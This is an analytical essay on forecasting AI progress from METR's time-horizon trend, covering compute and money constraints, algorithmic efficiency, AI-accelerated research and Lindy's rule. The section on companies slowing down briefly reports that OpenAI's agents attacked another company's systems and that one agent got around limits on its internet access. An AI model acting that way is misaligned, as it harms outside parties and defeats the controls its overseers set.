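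Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart misrepresents both what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. He is clearly right that horizons are shorter on real research, but his claim about growth is less certain. At 80% success, he finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. At 50% success, the rough curve has the horizon doubling about every four to five months since March, only slightly slower than METR's 3.6 months. Seven months of one company's estimates can't show whether that small difference is a break.

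METR has also tried a measure based on money, called the expenditure horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where human contributors spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

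This measure doesn't depend on a fixed list of tasks that models either pass or fail, so it may last longer. But it's new, and METR would have to test several generations of models to establish a trend before anyone could look for a break in it.

### Is a task that takes ten times as long always that much harder?

A straight line on METR's chart represents steady progress in ability only if each doubling of the time horizon is an equally large step for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's 228 tasks and results from 26 AI systems.

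Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, used item-response theory, which test designers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time. A task is difficult if even strong systems fail it, and a system is able if it succeeds on difficult tasks. They then compared each task's estimated difficulty with how long it takes a person. METR's method uses a straight line to relate difficulty to the logarithm of that time, but Nguyen and Fithian let the line bend to fit the data.

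Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This curve also predicted success on tasks left out of the fit somewhat better than METR's method did, mainly for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

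The flat stretch could help explain why growth seemed to speed up in 2024. The record time horizon rose from about 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, crossing most of the flat stretch. In that range, a small gain in ability could have produced a large gain in minutes.

Two findings suggest that the flat stretch isn't the whole explanation. First, Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each system's ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, the results matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 is a perfect match). METR's straight-line assumption had largely smoothed over the flat stretch, so its chart is close to a chart of ability, and both show a steeper slope since 2024. Second, Epoch's index began rising faster at around the same time. Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge the exponential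 growth in METR's data.

To say that AI progress is accelerating or stalling, we need a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that benchmarks mostly just rank models. If so, we can't say whether the gain from GPT-4 to o1 was larger than the gain from o1 to Opus 4.6.

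This objection applies to ability in general more than to the time horizon, which has a definite unit. Someone who asks when AI systems will complete month-long software tasks can count doublings without knowing whether each is equally hard. But they still have to assume that the relation between time and difficulty stays roughly the same for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian had no tasks longer than about 30 hours, and they warn that the relation could become unusually flat or steep beyond that. If the time horizon stalled at 100 hours, a forecaster would have to find out whether AI progress had slowed or whether tasks of that length were much harder than shorter ones.

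## What holds up the present AI trends, and what could bend them?

One way to find out would be to check whether the inputs, such as chips, money, researchers and better algorithms, were all still growing as before. If they were, harder tasks would be a more likely explanation than a slowdown. Several of these inputs can't keep growing at their present rates until 2030, so the trends could slow. They could also speed up, because AI systems have started to do part of the research that improves them.

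### What would the trends need by 2030?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast the main inputs are growing. The last column of the table extends each rate from 2026 to 2030.

| Input | Growth per year | Date of the data | Rise over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for a training run | 4–5× | 2010 to 2024 | 256–625× |
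| Total capacity of AI chips | 3.3× | 2026 | about 120× |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2–3× | 2023 to 2025 | 16–81× |
| Revenue of AI companies | about 3× | 2026 | 81× |

Training runs have been growing faster than the total capacity of AI chips. If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year and total capacity 3.3-fold, the share of capacity that goes into those runs rises by about 36% a year. That share has some room to grow, since OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments. Growing 36% a year, a share of 10% would reach about 35% after four years. But developers find better algorithms through experiments, so giving training runs a larger share would eventually slow algorithmic progress.

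Money is a tighter limit. AI hardware offers about 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, so growing capacity 3.3 times a year means spending about 2.4 times as much each year. If the world spent $500 billion on AI hardware and data centres in 2026, keeping up that growth would take about $2.8 trillion in 2028 and over $15 trillion in 2030, roughly half of what the American economy produces in a year.

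Investors still provide most of this money, and they expect revenue to follow. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the combined revenue of the leading companies (without Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Combined growth can accelerate like this without either of the two main companies speeding up, because the faster-growing one makes up more of the total each year. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

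Power needs grow more slowly than computing capacity because chips become more efficient. If their efficiency doubles every 2.6 years, as it has for computers in general since 2000, capacity that grows 3.3 times a year needs about 2.5 times as much electricity each year. At that rate, even a demand of 10 gigawatts in 2026 would reach about 400 by 2030, not far below the average consumption of the whole United States. Local opposition also stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

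An input such as memory can seem plentiful until shortly before it runs out. Suppose AI data centres use 20% of the memory chips the world produces, their demand grows 3.3-fold a year, and total production grows by 20% a year. They would need the entire output after about 19 months. These numbers are made up, but the same pattern applies to any input that AI shares with other industries. AI's use of an input can grow much faster than the supply only while its share is small. After that, AI companies have to outbid other buyers or wait for new factories.

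Shortages of memory and power may delay companies first, because factories and power stations take years to build. These delays can end as long as someone keeps paying for construction, so the first lasting limit is probably money, towards the end of the decade, unless AI has made the economy much larger by then.

### How fast are algorithms improving?

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled.

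The estimates vary widely. For pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 3× a year. A 2025 study found 1.5× for small models and 2.5× for the largest. Estimates for the whole training process are higher, and one published in February 2026 is 10× a year. Over four years, 1.5× a year compounds to about 5×, and 10× a year to 10,000×.

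Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated 3.5× a year for the whole process, with a 95% range of about 1.9× to 37×.

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually estimate how much a model should have improved from its additional compute and attribute the rest to algorithms. If a company used more compute than researchers thought, they will overestimate its algorithmic progress. This has become a bigger problem since 2024, because companies have published little about their training runs.

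Some of the remaining improvement also comes from data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. This matters for forecasts because some of these gains can't continue. Developers can throw out the worst web pages only once, but they can keep producing exercises for reinforcement learning, perhaps with help from AI systems. Data for that later stage of training is therefore less likely to run out.

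Algorithmic progress may also stop if compute stops growing. Many of the best methods help large models much more than small ones. Cunningham's team gives an extreme example, in which capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T like this:

C = min(A, T) × T

If A is larger than T, better algorithms achieve nothing until the developer gets more compute. The real relation is surely less strict, and developers may have concentrated on methods for large models because they expected to build such models. Still, a forecaster who expects algorithms to keep improving when compute growth slows is relying on an untested assumption.

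A rough check suggests that the middle estimates were about right until recently. According to the figures Cunningham's team uses, tripling either compute or algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to Epoch AI's capabilities index. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it would add almost 10 points a year, and if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it would add another 7. The total, about 17, is close to the 15 points a year Epoch has measured since 2024.

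### What would a compute slowdown do to time horizons?

Whitfill and his co-authors wanted to know what happens to METR's trend if compute grows more slowly. They assume that the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute:

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

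E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The formula is much like the one Bloom and colleagues used for chips, with compute in place of researchers.

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles down once the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast. From then on,

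growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

So if compute for experiments grows half as fast, algorithms soon improve half as fast too. Whitfill's team also assumes that companies divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions. Both then grow at the same rate, which leads to

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates between 2019 and 2025, so the factor γ × (1 + λ/β) must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

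Whitfill's team estimates γ at about 0.45 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, doubling training compute without new algorithms makes the horizon 37% longer. Doubling compute for both training and experiments makes it about 85% longer once the algorithms have caught up. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the horizon doubles about every six months, close to METR's long-run figure of seven months.

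To test part of its model, the team compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use nearly the same algorithms but very different amounts of compute. As the team predicted, the horizon rose with compute along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, with similar slopes for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model had used its compute. However, the line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the test covered only two families.

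Whitfill's team based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections from September 2025. Under those projections, compute grows at about its old pace until around 2028, and then more slowly. Extending the simple trend gives a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2029, but the team's model predicts it in 2033. At 80% success, the slowdown delays the same milestone by seven years.

A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones. If growth falls to a third of its old rate in 2028, a horizon that the old trend would have reached one year later takes three years instead, a delay of two years. One that would have taken three years takes nine, a delay of six. Horizons at 80% success are shorter, so they have more doublings left when the slowdown begins, and milestones measured at that success rate are delayed more.

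The team also tried a version in which compute has diminishing returns, as the flattening line suggested. In that version, the projected delay in reaching a one-week horizon was seven years instead of two.

### Have the model's assumptions held?

Assuming a constant growth rate has produced forecasts that are too slow. Starting from GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives a horizon of one 40-hour work week in about January 2028. GPT-6 Astra reportedly reached that horizon in September 2026, well before OpenAI's planned slowdown. Even if that report somewhat overstates the result, a version of the forecasting model that puts one-week horizons in the 2030s is hard to defend.

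This is consistent with the growth rate of horizons being proportional to that of compute, because the ratio between the two rates may have increased. Suppose compute grows as before but horizons now double every four months. Halving compute growth would then lead to a doubling time of eight months, rather than the fourteen in the original calculation. But if the ratio changed once, a forecaster can't count on it to stay constant during a slowdown.

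OpenAI's spending projections are also more than a year old, and Todd's figures suggest that leading companies can now afford more than they could then. If the slowdown came in 2030 instead of 2028, horizons that double every four months would go through six more doublings, a 64-fold increase. A one-month horizon would then arrive before the slowdown began.

In the basic model, only compute limits algorithmic progress, so extra researchers make no difference. When Whitfill's team added human staff to the model, they found that halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But human staff grow slowly compared with compute, and AI systems that do research could multiply much faster. Whitfill's team says the model rules out an acceleration driven by software alone.

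### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies use their own systems a lot. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, which would come to $150,000 over 250 working days. A company is unlikely to spend that much on something useless, but the spending doesn't show how much faster the research goes.

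Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar change, from researchers copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot to agents writing and editing whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite its figure that the average engineer merged about 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa, lead author of METR's original study of time horizons, argues that this doesn't necessarily mean research is 8 times as fast, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

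Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and AI makes it 8 times as fast. Coding now takes one sixteenth of the original total time and everything else still takes half, so the whole job is only about 1.8 times as fast. Researchers can also use AI to write code for testing ideas they would previously have dismissed, which increases the amount of code more than the number of discoveries.

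Employees' own estimates are even higher, and harder to trust. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that staff estimated AI made them about 4 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October they put it at about 12 times with the company's best internal model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says the October figure came from informal polls on Slack, which METR considered very weak evidence.

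The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the November investigation that found the pace had roughly doubled. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the doubling. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by helping human researchers rather than by working alone.

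*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates of the recent pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. The old pace may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look faster. As with the speed-up of 2024, much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

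If METR's main estimate is right, algorithmic progress must have more than doubled its pace. By the earlier calculation, compute adds almost 10 points a year to the capabilities index and algorithms add about 7. For the total to rise from 17 to 32 points a year with the same growth in training compute, algorithms would have to add about 22, three times as much as before, which corresponds to efficiency growing roughly 30-fold a year. That figure is only a rough guide because Anthropic uses its own version of the index, but it is far above nearly all published estimates. Either algorithms are now improving extraordinarily fast, or the acceleration is smaller than METR's main estimate.

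Researchers also disagree about how much AI contributed to Anthropic's acceleration. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out training compute as an explanation, but experiments need compute too. In his formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling both doubles progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by 46%, so he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic had good reason to buy more compute for experiments once AI helped its researchers have more ideas.

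His argument partly restores the case for Whitfill's model, which counts compute for experiments as well as for training. It also affects the forecast. The acceleration could continue after growth in compute slows if AI labour alone caused it, but if AI labour needs more compute to be useful, a shortage of chips or money would limit both compute and the contribution of AI labour.

### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

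AI that speeds up research doesn't necessarily lead to ever faster progress. Cunningham's team asks whether progress would keep accelerating if all outside inputs, such as human researchers and compute, stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it requires

return to research × research gain per point × points from better algorithms > 1

Points are measured on Epoch's capabilities index. The last factor is about 6.5, which gives the 7 points for a tripling of efficiency. The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both had roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham's team sets this factor to 1. The condition then holds if each additional point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

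They compare this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Even if the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported is real, it comes to only 9% per point (1.09^16 is about 4). Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points.

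With a gain of 9% per point, the product of the three factors is about 0.56. If someone improves the algorithms by 10%, the resulting models help researchers find another 5.6%, then another 3.1%, and so on. The total levels off at about 23%. If the product were above 1, each round would be larger than the one before.

The result depends a lot on how fast algorithms have been improving. If efficiency grows 10-fold a year instead of threefold, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which is below the 9%. But staff surveys probably exaggerate the benefits of AI. If researchers became only twice as productive over those 16 points, the gain would be about 4% per point. In a note for METR (2026), two members of the team call their numbers "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

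Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical. In September 2026 he estimated that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while Cunningham's team calculated about 1.7 times. In the team's model, Naam's figure would mean that AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the same 16 points. An important part of the disagreement is therefore how much AI helps researchers, and none of the companies has published a controlled experiment that measures this.

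Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that Naam also saw no sign that overall progress was accelerating. METR's November report weakens that argument because it included unreleased models that he couldn't have seen. His argument about diminishing returns is stronger. Noahpinion also cites work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas showing that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last.

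Diminishing returns could make an acceleration temporary. Suppose a training run has two parts that each cost $50 million, and AI agents are good at improving only one of them. Making that part 10 times cheaper would cut the total from $100 million to $55 million, but even making it free would leave a total of $50 million. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples and leave the rest to people. A better robot can reach higher branches, so although today's agents find only easy improvements, later agents may find harder ones.

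The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI agents' current weaknesses may not hold them back for long. According to Noahpinion, he compares AI research to mathematics, in which models went from failing at four-digit addition to solving famous problems within a few years. That is a reasonable warning against extrapolating from those weaknesses. But AI research may not speed up as suddenly as mathematics did, because a new training method may need an expensive experiment to test it, while a proof can be checked immediately.

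METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. Infobae reports that METR isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

### What happens when companies choose to slow down?

A trend can also bend because people decide it should. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, after its agents attacked another company's systems. In September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

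So far, these decisions have had no clear effect on the measured trends, and a short pause would be nearly impossible to detect. If time horizons double every four months, stopping all progress for two weeks would make them about 8% shorter than expected, and the error range for a single model is many times larger than that. A six-month pause across the whole industry would leave horizons at about a third of their expected length, which would be easy to see.

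A pause at one company has less effect on the record because another company can set it. Shelving a release can make public progress appear slower even if the company keeps improving its internal models. Training can also catch up after a pause. If total chip capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it rises by about 80% during a six-month pause, so the next training runs could be larger than the ones they replace.

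A pause followed by growth at the old rate delays the trend without changing its slope, so it isn't a break. A lasting limit on compute could break the trend. In Whitfill's model, a rule that halved the growth of compute would also halve the growth of time horizons. Tadepalli favours restrictions on research compute because he thinks such compute explains much of the acceleration.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. METR was investigating Anthropic at the time and later found that the company's pace had roughly doubled. This shows that public support for a slowdown is weak evidence that one has begun. It doesn't prove that the appeal failed, because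 METR's data ended in October and a training run takes months to plan and complete.

Anthropic might also slow its competitors by withholding information. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says the company removed details from METR's report partly because they could have shown others how to go faster. Outsiders can't measure the effect on other companies.

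Companies could also commit to acting when a measurement crosses some threshold, but people may disagree about whether it has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

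Decisions about data centres may matter more than short pauses. Cunningham and colleagues cite $85 billion worth of American projects cancelled over three years. A cancelled data centre does not affect AI progress until it would have opened, often years later, so forecasters could see this kind of slowdown in construction plans well before it appeared in any benchmark.

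## How should a forecast allow for a break?

A forecaster who watches construction plans assumes that a trend has causes worth modelling. Other forecasters distrust such models and extend the trend line. Some critics think neither method helps much with abilities that AI systems don't have yet.

### Extend the line or model the inputs?

The best argument for extending the line is that a line through past results includes the effects of every cause, even those nobody has identified. People can list the obstacles they see, but not the inventions that will get around them, so they often expect progress to stop too early. IBM's scientists made this mistake with Moore's law, and Charap's team made it with hard disks.

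The best argument for modelling the inputs to a trend is that extending a trend line can't show when one of them will run out. Carey saw that budgets couldn't keep up with OpenAI's trend in training compute, and anyone who extended that trend was soon badly wrong. Whitfill's compute-slowdown model applies similar reasoning to time horizons.

These examples suggest that some limits deserve more trust than others. Carey needed only arithmetic, because a company can't spend more money than it has or can raise. Charap's limit depended on a particular way of recording data, and engineers found another way. But engineers were right about heat in processors, so a forecaster can't dismiss every technical limit.

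### What happened to the forecasts for 2026?

In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour record by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 got halfway there within weeks, and she revised her forecast in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. She didn't take METR's estimate for that model literally, but she noted that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

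Cotra's January forecast had stayed close to the long-run trend. The faster trend since 2024, with a four-month doubling time, would have taken the horizon from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to more than 45 hours by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra reportedly reached a work week, or about 40 hours, in September. Extrapolation would therefore have worked well, but only from the faster trend. Cotra's correction may also be slightly too large, since one more doubling after September gives 80 hours by the end of the year.

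Forecasters who modelled the inputs were surprised too. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has a model in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's November report on Anthropic implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

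That was a bad miss if METR's estimate is right, but a straight line cannot represent a speed-up caused by AI at all. The team also used the model to work out what the speed-up would mean, by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" was February 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI. When the team also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the predicted dates were later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

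These methods don't confirm each other as much as they seem to, because several of them rely on the same METR report. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra's view that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but also reports that she wants far more and better concrete evidence.

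Other forecasters also underestimated the models of early 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes two model generations in a row that were better than its author expected. This is weak evidence that the next surprise will also be upwards, because all these forecasters were watching the same few models. Naam compared similar forecasts with real research tasks at OpenAI and found the forecasts much too high.

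### Can the difficulty of a task give a better forecast?

Extrapolating a trend is useful only once there has been some progress to measure. If every AI system fails at a task, scores on it stay near zero, and a straight line through those scores may put success decades or centuries away.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) recommends extrapolating only for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For other tasks, he would estimate the difficulty from first principles. He points to a 2016 list by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The list omits programming, mathematics and answering questions, which were among the most important AI abilities by 2025. Anyone who expected future AI to be a better version of the AI of 2016 would have missed them.

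Erdil bases his own estimate on the human brain, which performs about 10^15 operations per second. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain has performed about 10^24 operations by adulthood. The largest AI training runs had passed that number by 2025, and Erdil concludes that developers mainly lack the right algorithm. Evolution produced one, and he estimates that finding it again would take at most 10^45 operations.

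Erdil then treats every order of magnitude between the compute already spent and 10^45 operations as equally likely to contain the amount needed. If developers have spent 10^30 operations, 15 orders of magnitude remain. He expects cumulative compute to grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of the 15 and gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong, but thinks the true figure is significantly higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

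This method allows for a sudden new ability, which extrapolating a line doesn't. But 10^45 is an upper limit, and the search could be much easier. If the limit were 10^36, the same calculation would give 50% instead of 20%. The thousandfold growth in compute is also an extrapolation, so a break in that trend could still make Erdil's forecast wrong.

### Should forecasters give a date at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that smarter-than-human AI would probably kill everyone, decline to predict when it will arrive. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they accept that a steady trend often continues for another year or two, but argue that nobody knows how far it must go to reach smarter-than-human AI. A forecaster could predict a language model's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, without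 knowing how well the model will play chess.

The AI Futures Project has struggled with this problem. It forecasts when AI companies would rather lay off all their software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the required time horizon, at 80% success, from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by more than six months. Later, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called it unclear whether any finite time horizon would be enough. They now prefer to forecast from how much AI speeds up programmers.

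Cotra says long horizons may be hard to interpret because several people can split up a month-long project more easily than a one-hour debugging job. An AI system that reliably does 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects by dividing them into parts. Its measured horizon could then rise sharply without much change in ability. Her colleague Tom suggested measuring how long a task takes a large team instead of one person.

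Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right about the events they care about most. But a company that wants to know when AI will do month-long software projects has already chosen the level of capability on the trend line that it wants to date. And people who set budgets or write laws have to assume something about timing, even if they don't state it.

### Lindy's rule

A forecaster who knows only a trend's age can use Lindy's rule to estimate the probability that it will end. The name comes from a New York delicatessen where comedians guessed how long a show would run from how long it had already lasted. The physicist J. Richard Gott proposed a mathematical version in 1993.

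Suppose a trend lasts L years in total, and a forecaster comes across it at a random moment, when a fraction f of its life has passed. Its age is then T = f × L. It will last at least s more years if L is at least T + s, which means that f is at most T/(T + s). Since f is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the chance of this is T/(T + s). So

chance that the trend ends within s years = s / (T + s)

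Under a rule that estimates how much longer a trend will last from its age alone, a trend that has lasted seven years has a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within the next two and a 50% chance of lasting another seven. Astral Codex Ten gives the same 22% figure for AI progress since 2019.

The rule makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the forecaster arrives at a random moment. This is doubtful for AI, because people tend to study a trend when it is doing something unusual. The second is that nothing is known about how long such trends last. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* points out that the rule amounts to a yearly risk of 1/age, which keeps falling as the trend gets older. It would give a 90-year-old person an even chance of living to 180. The paper recommends including any known time scale. For example, a forecaster who expects money for AI to last about four years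 on average could use a constant risk of one quarter per year. The chance of a break within 28 months would then be 44%, whatever the trend's age.

The usual summary of the rule, that things last about as long again as they already have, could refer to either the median or the average remaining lifetime. In Gott's version, the median remaining lifetime equals the trend's current age, T, and the average is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. The appendix of *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) assumes instead that the average remaining lifetime is proportional to age. If the average equals the age, the chance of lasting s more years is (T/(T + s))². The seven-year-old trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years, compared with 22% in Gott's version.

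Scott Alexander recommends Lindy's rule in Astral Codex Ten only as a default, and thinks it is better to understand the process behind a trend. The rule is still a useful check on forecasters who extend a trend without giving a probability that it will break.

### A worked forecast

In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. How long will it take AI systems to reach a horizon of 167 hours (about a month of full-time work) or 2,000 hours (about a year)?

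The number of doublings is log₂(167/16) = 3.4 for the month and log₂(2,000/16) = 7 for the year. The table assumes four months per doubling and uses Lindy's rule for the chance of a break.

| | 167 hours | 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed | 3.4 | 7 |
| Time needed without a break | 13.5 months | 28 months |
| Date without a break | mid-2027 | September 2028 |
| Chance of a break first, if the trend began in 2019 | 14% | 25% |
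| Chance of a break first, if it began in 2024 | 36% | 54% |

Dating the trend from 2024 instead of 2019 more than doubles the estimated chance of a break. The later date is the better choice here because the four-month doubling time began only around 2024, when the seven-month trend broke, and a forecaster who uses the faster rate should also use its shorter history. A forecaster could still defend 2019, because time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since then.

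The starting value is uncertain too. Sixteen hours was a lower bound, and if the true horizon was 32 hours, both dates come four months earlier. The systematic error that ErnestScribbler tested, a factor of 2.3, would shift them by almost five months in either direction.

Like *AI 2027*, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* is an older forecast to compare with the calculation above. It used the faster trend to predict month-long tasks by the end of 2027, though its author jokingly called it irresponsible. The calculation gives a date about half a year earlier. It also gives 32 hours for September 2026, slightly less than Astra's reported 40 hours.

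Lindy's rule doesn't predict what comes after a break. METR's report on Anthropic is a reason to take an acceleration seriously, but a shortage of money or chips could cause a slowdown. Suppose the break comes in February 2027, nine months into the forecast, when the horizon has reached 76 hours. The remaining 4.7 doublings would then take a little over three years if the doubling time lengthened to eight months, or less than ten months if it shortened to two.

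Suppose also that both kinds of break are equally likely. The forecast for a 2,000-hour horizon then looks like this:

| Scenario | Date reached | Probability, trend from 2019 | Probability, trend from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth from February 2027 | November 2027 | 12.5% | 27% |
| No break | September 2028 | 75% | 46% |
| Slower growth from February 2027 | April 2030 | 12.5% | 27% |

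The median date is September 2028 in both columns, but the chance of reaching 2,000 hours before 2028 is more than twice as high in the second. Publishing only the median would hide this difference. The equal split and the new doubling times are guesses. A complete stop is also possible, and it would leave the horizon permanently below 2,000 hours.

### From a line to a usable forecast

A forecaster should first write down exactly what the trend describes and where it has held. For time horizons, this could be "On software tasks like METR's, the length of the longest task that the best AI system completes half the time has doubled about every four months since 2024, up to about 16 hours." Both milestones in the worked forecast are far outside that range. Nguyen and Fithian found that a tenfold increase in task length can be much easier for AI at some lengths than at others, so the next ten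 doublings may be easier or harder than the last ten.

The description should also rule out common misreadings. METR (2026) stresses that a time horizon is not how long an AI system can work on its own. A forecast of 167-hour horizons therefore does not mean that companies will leave AI agents to work alone for a month.

The forecaster can then list the inputs and check what level each would have to reach by the forecast date. At the growth rates in the previous section, spending on AI hardware and data centres would be about $2.8 trillion in 2028, the year horizons are forecast to reach 2,000 hours. A forecaster who doubts that companies can raise that much has reason to give a slowdown more weight. Reaching a month-long horizon in mid-2027 would require much less additional money.

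Hindcasts show how far off the method has been. The table applies both doubling times to two earlier starting points:

| Start | Forecast for | With seven-month doubling | With four-month doubling | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | February 2025 | 34 minutes | 3.1 hours | 1 hour |
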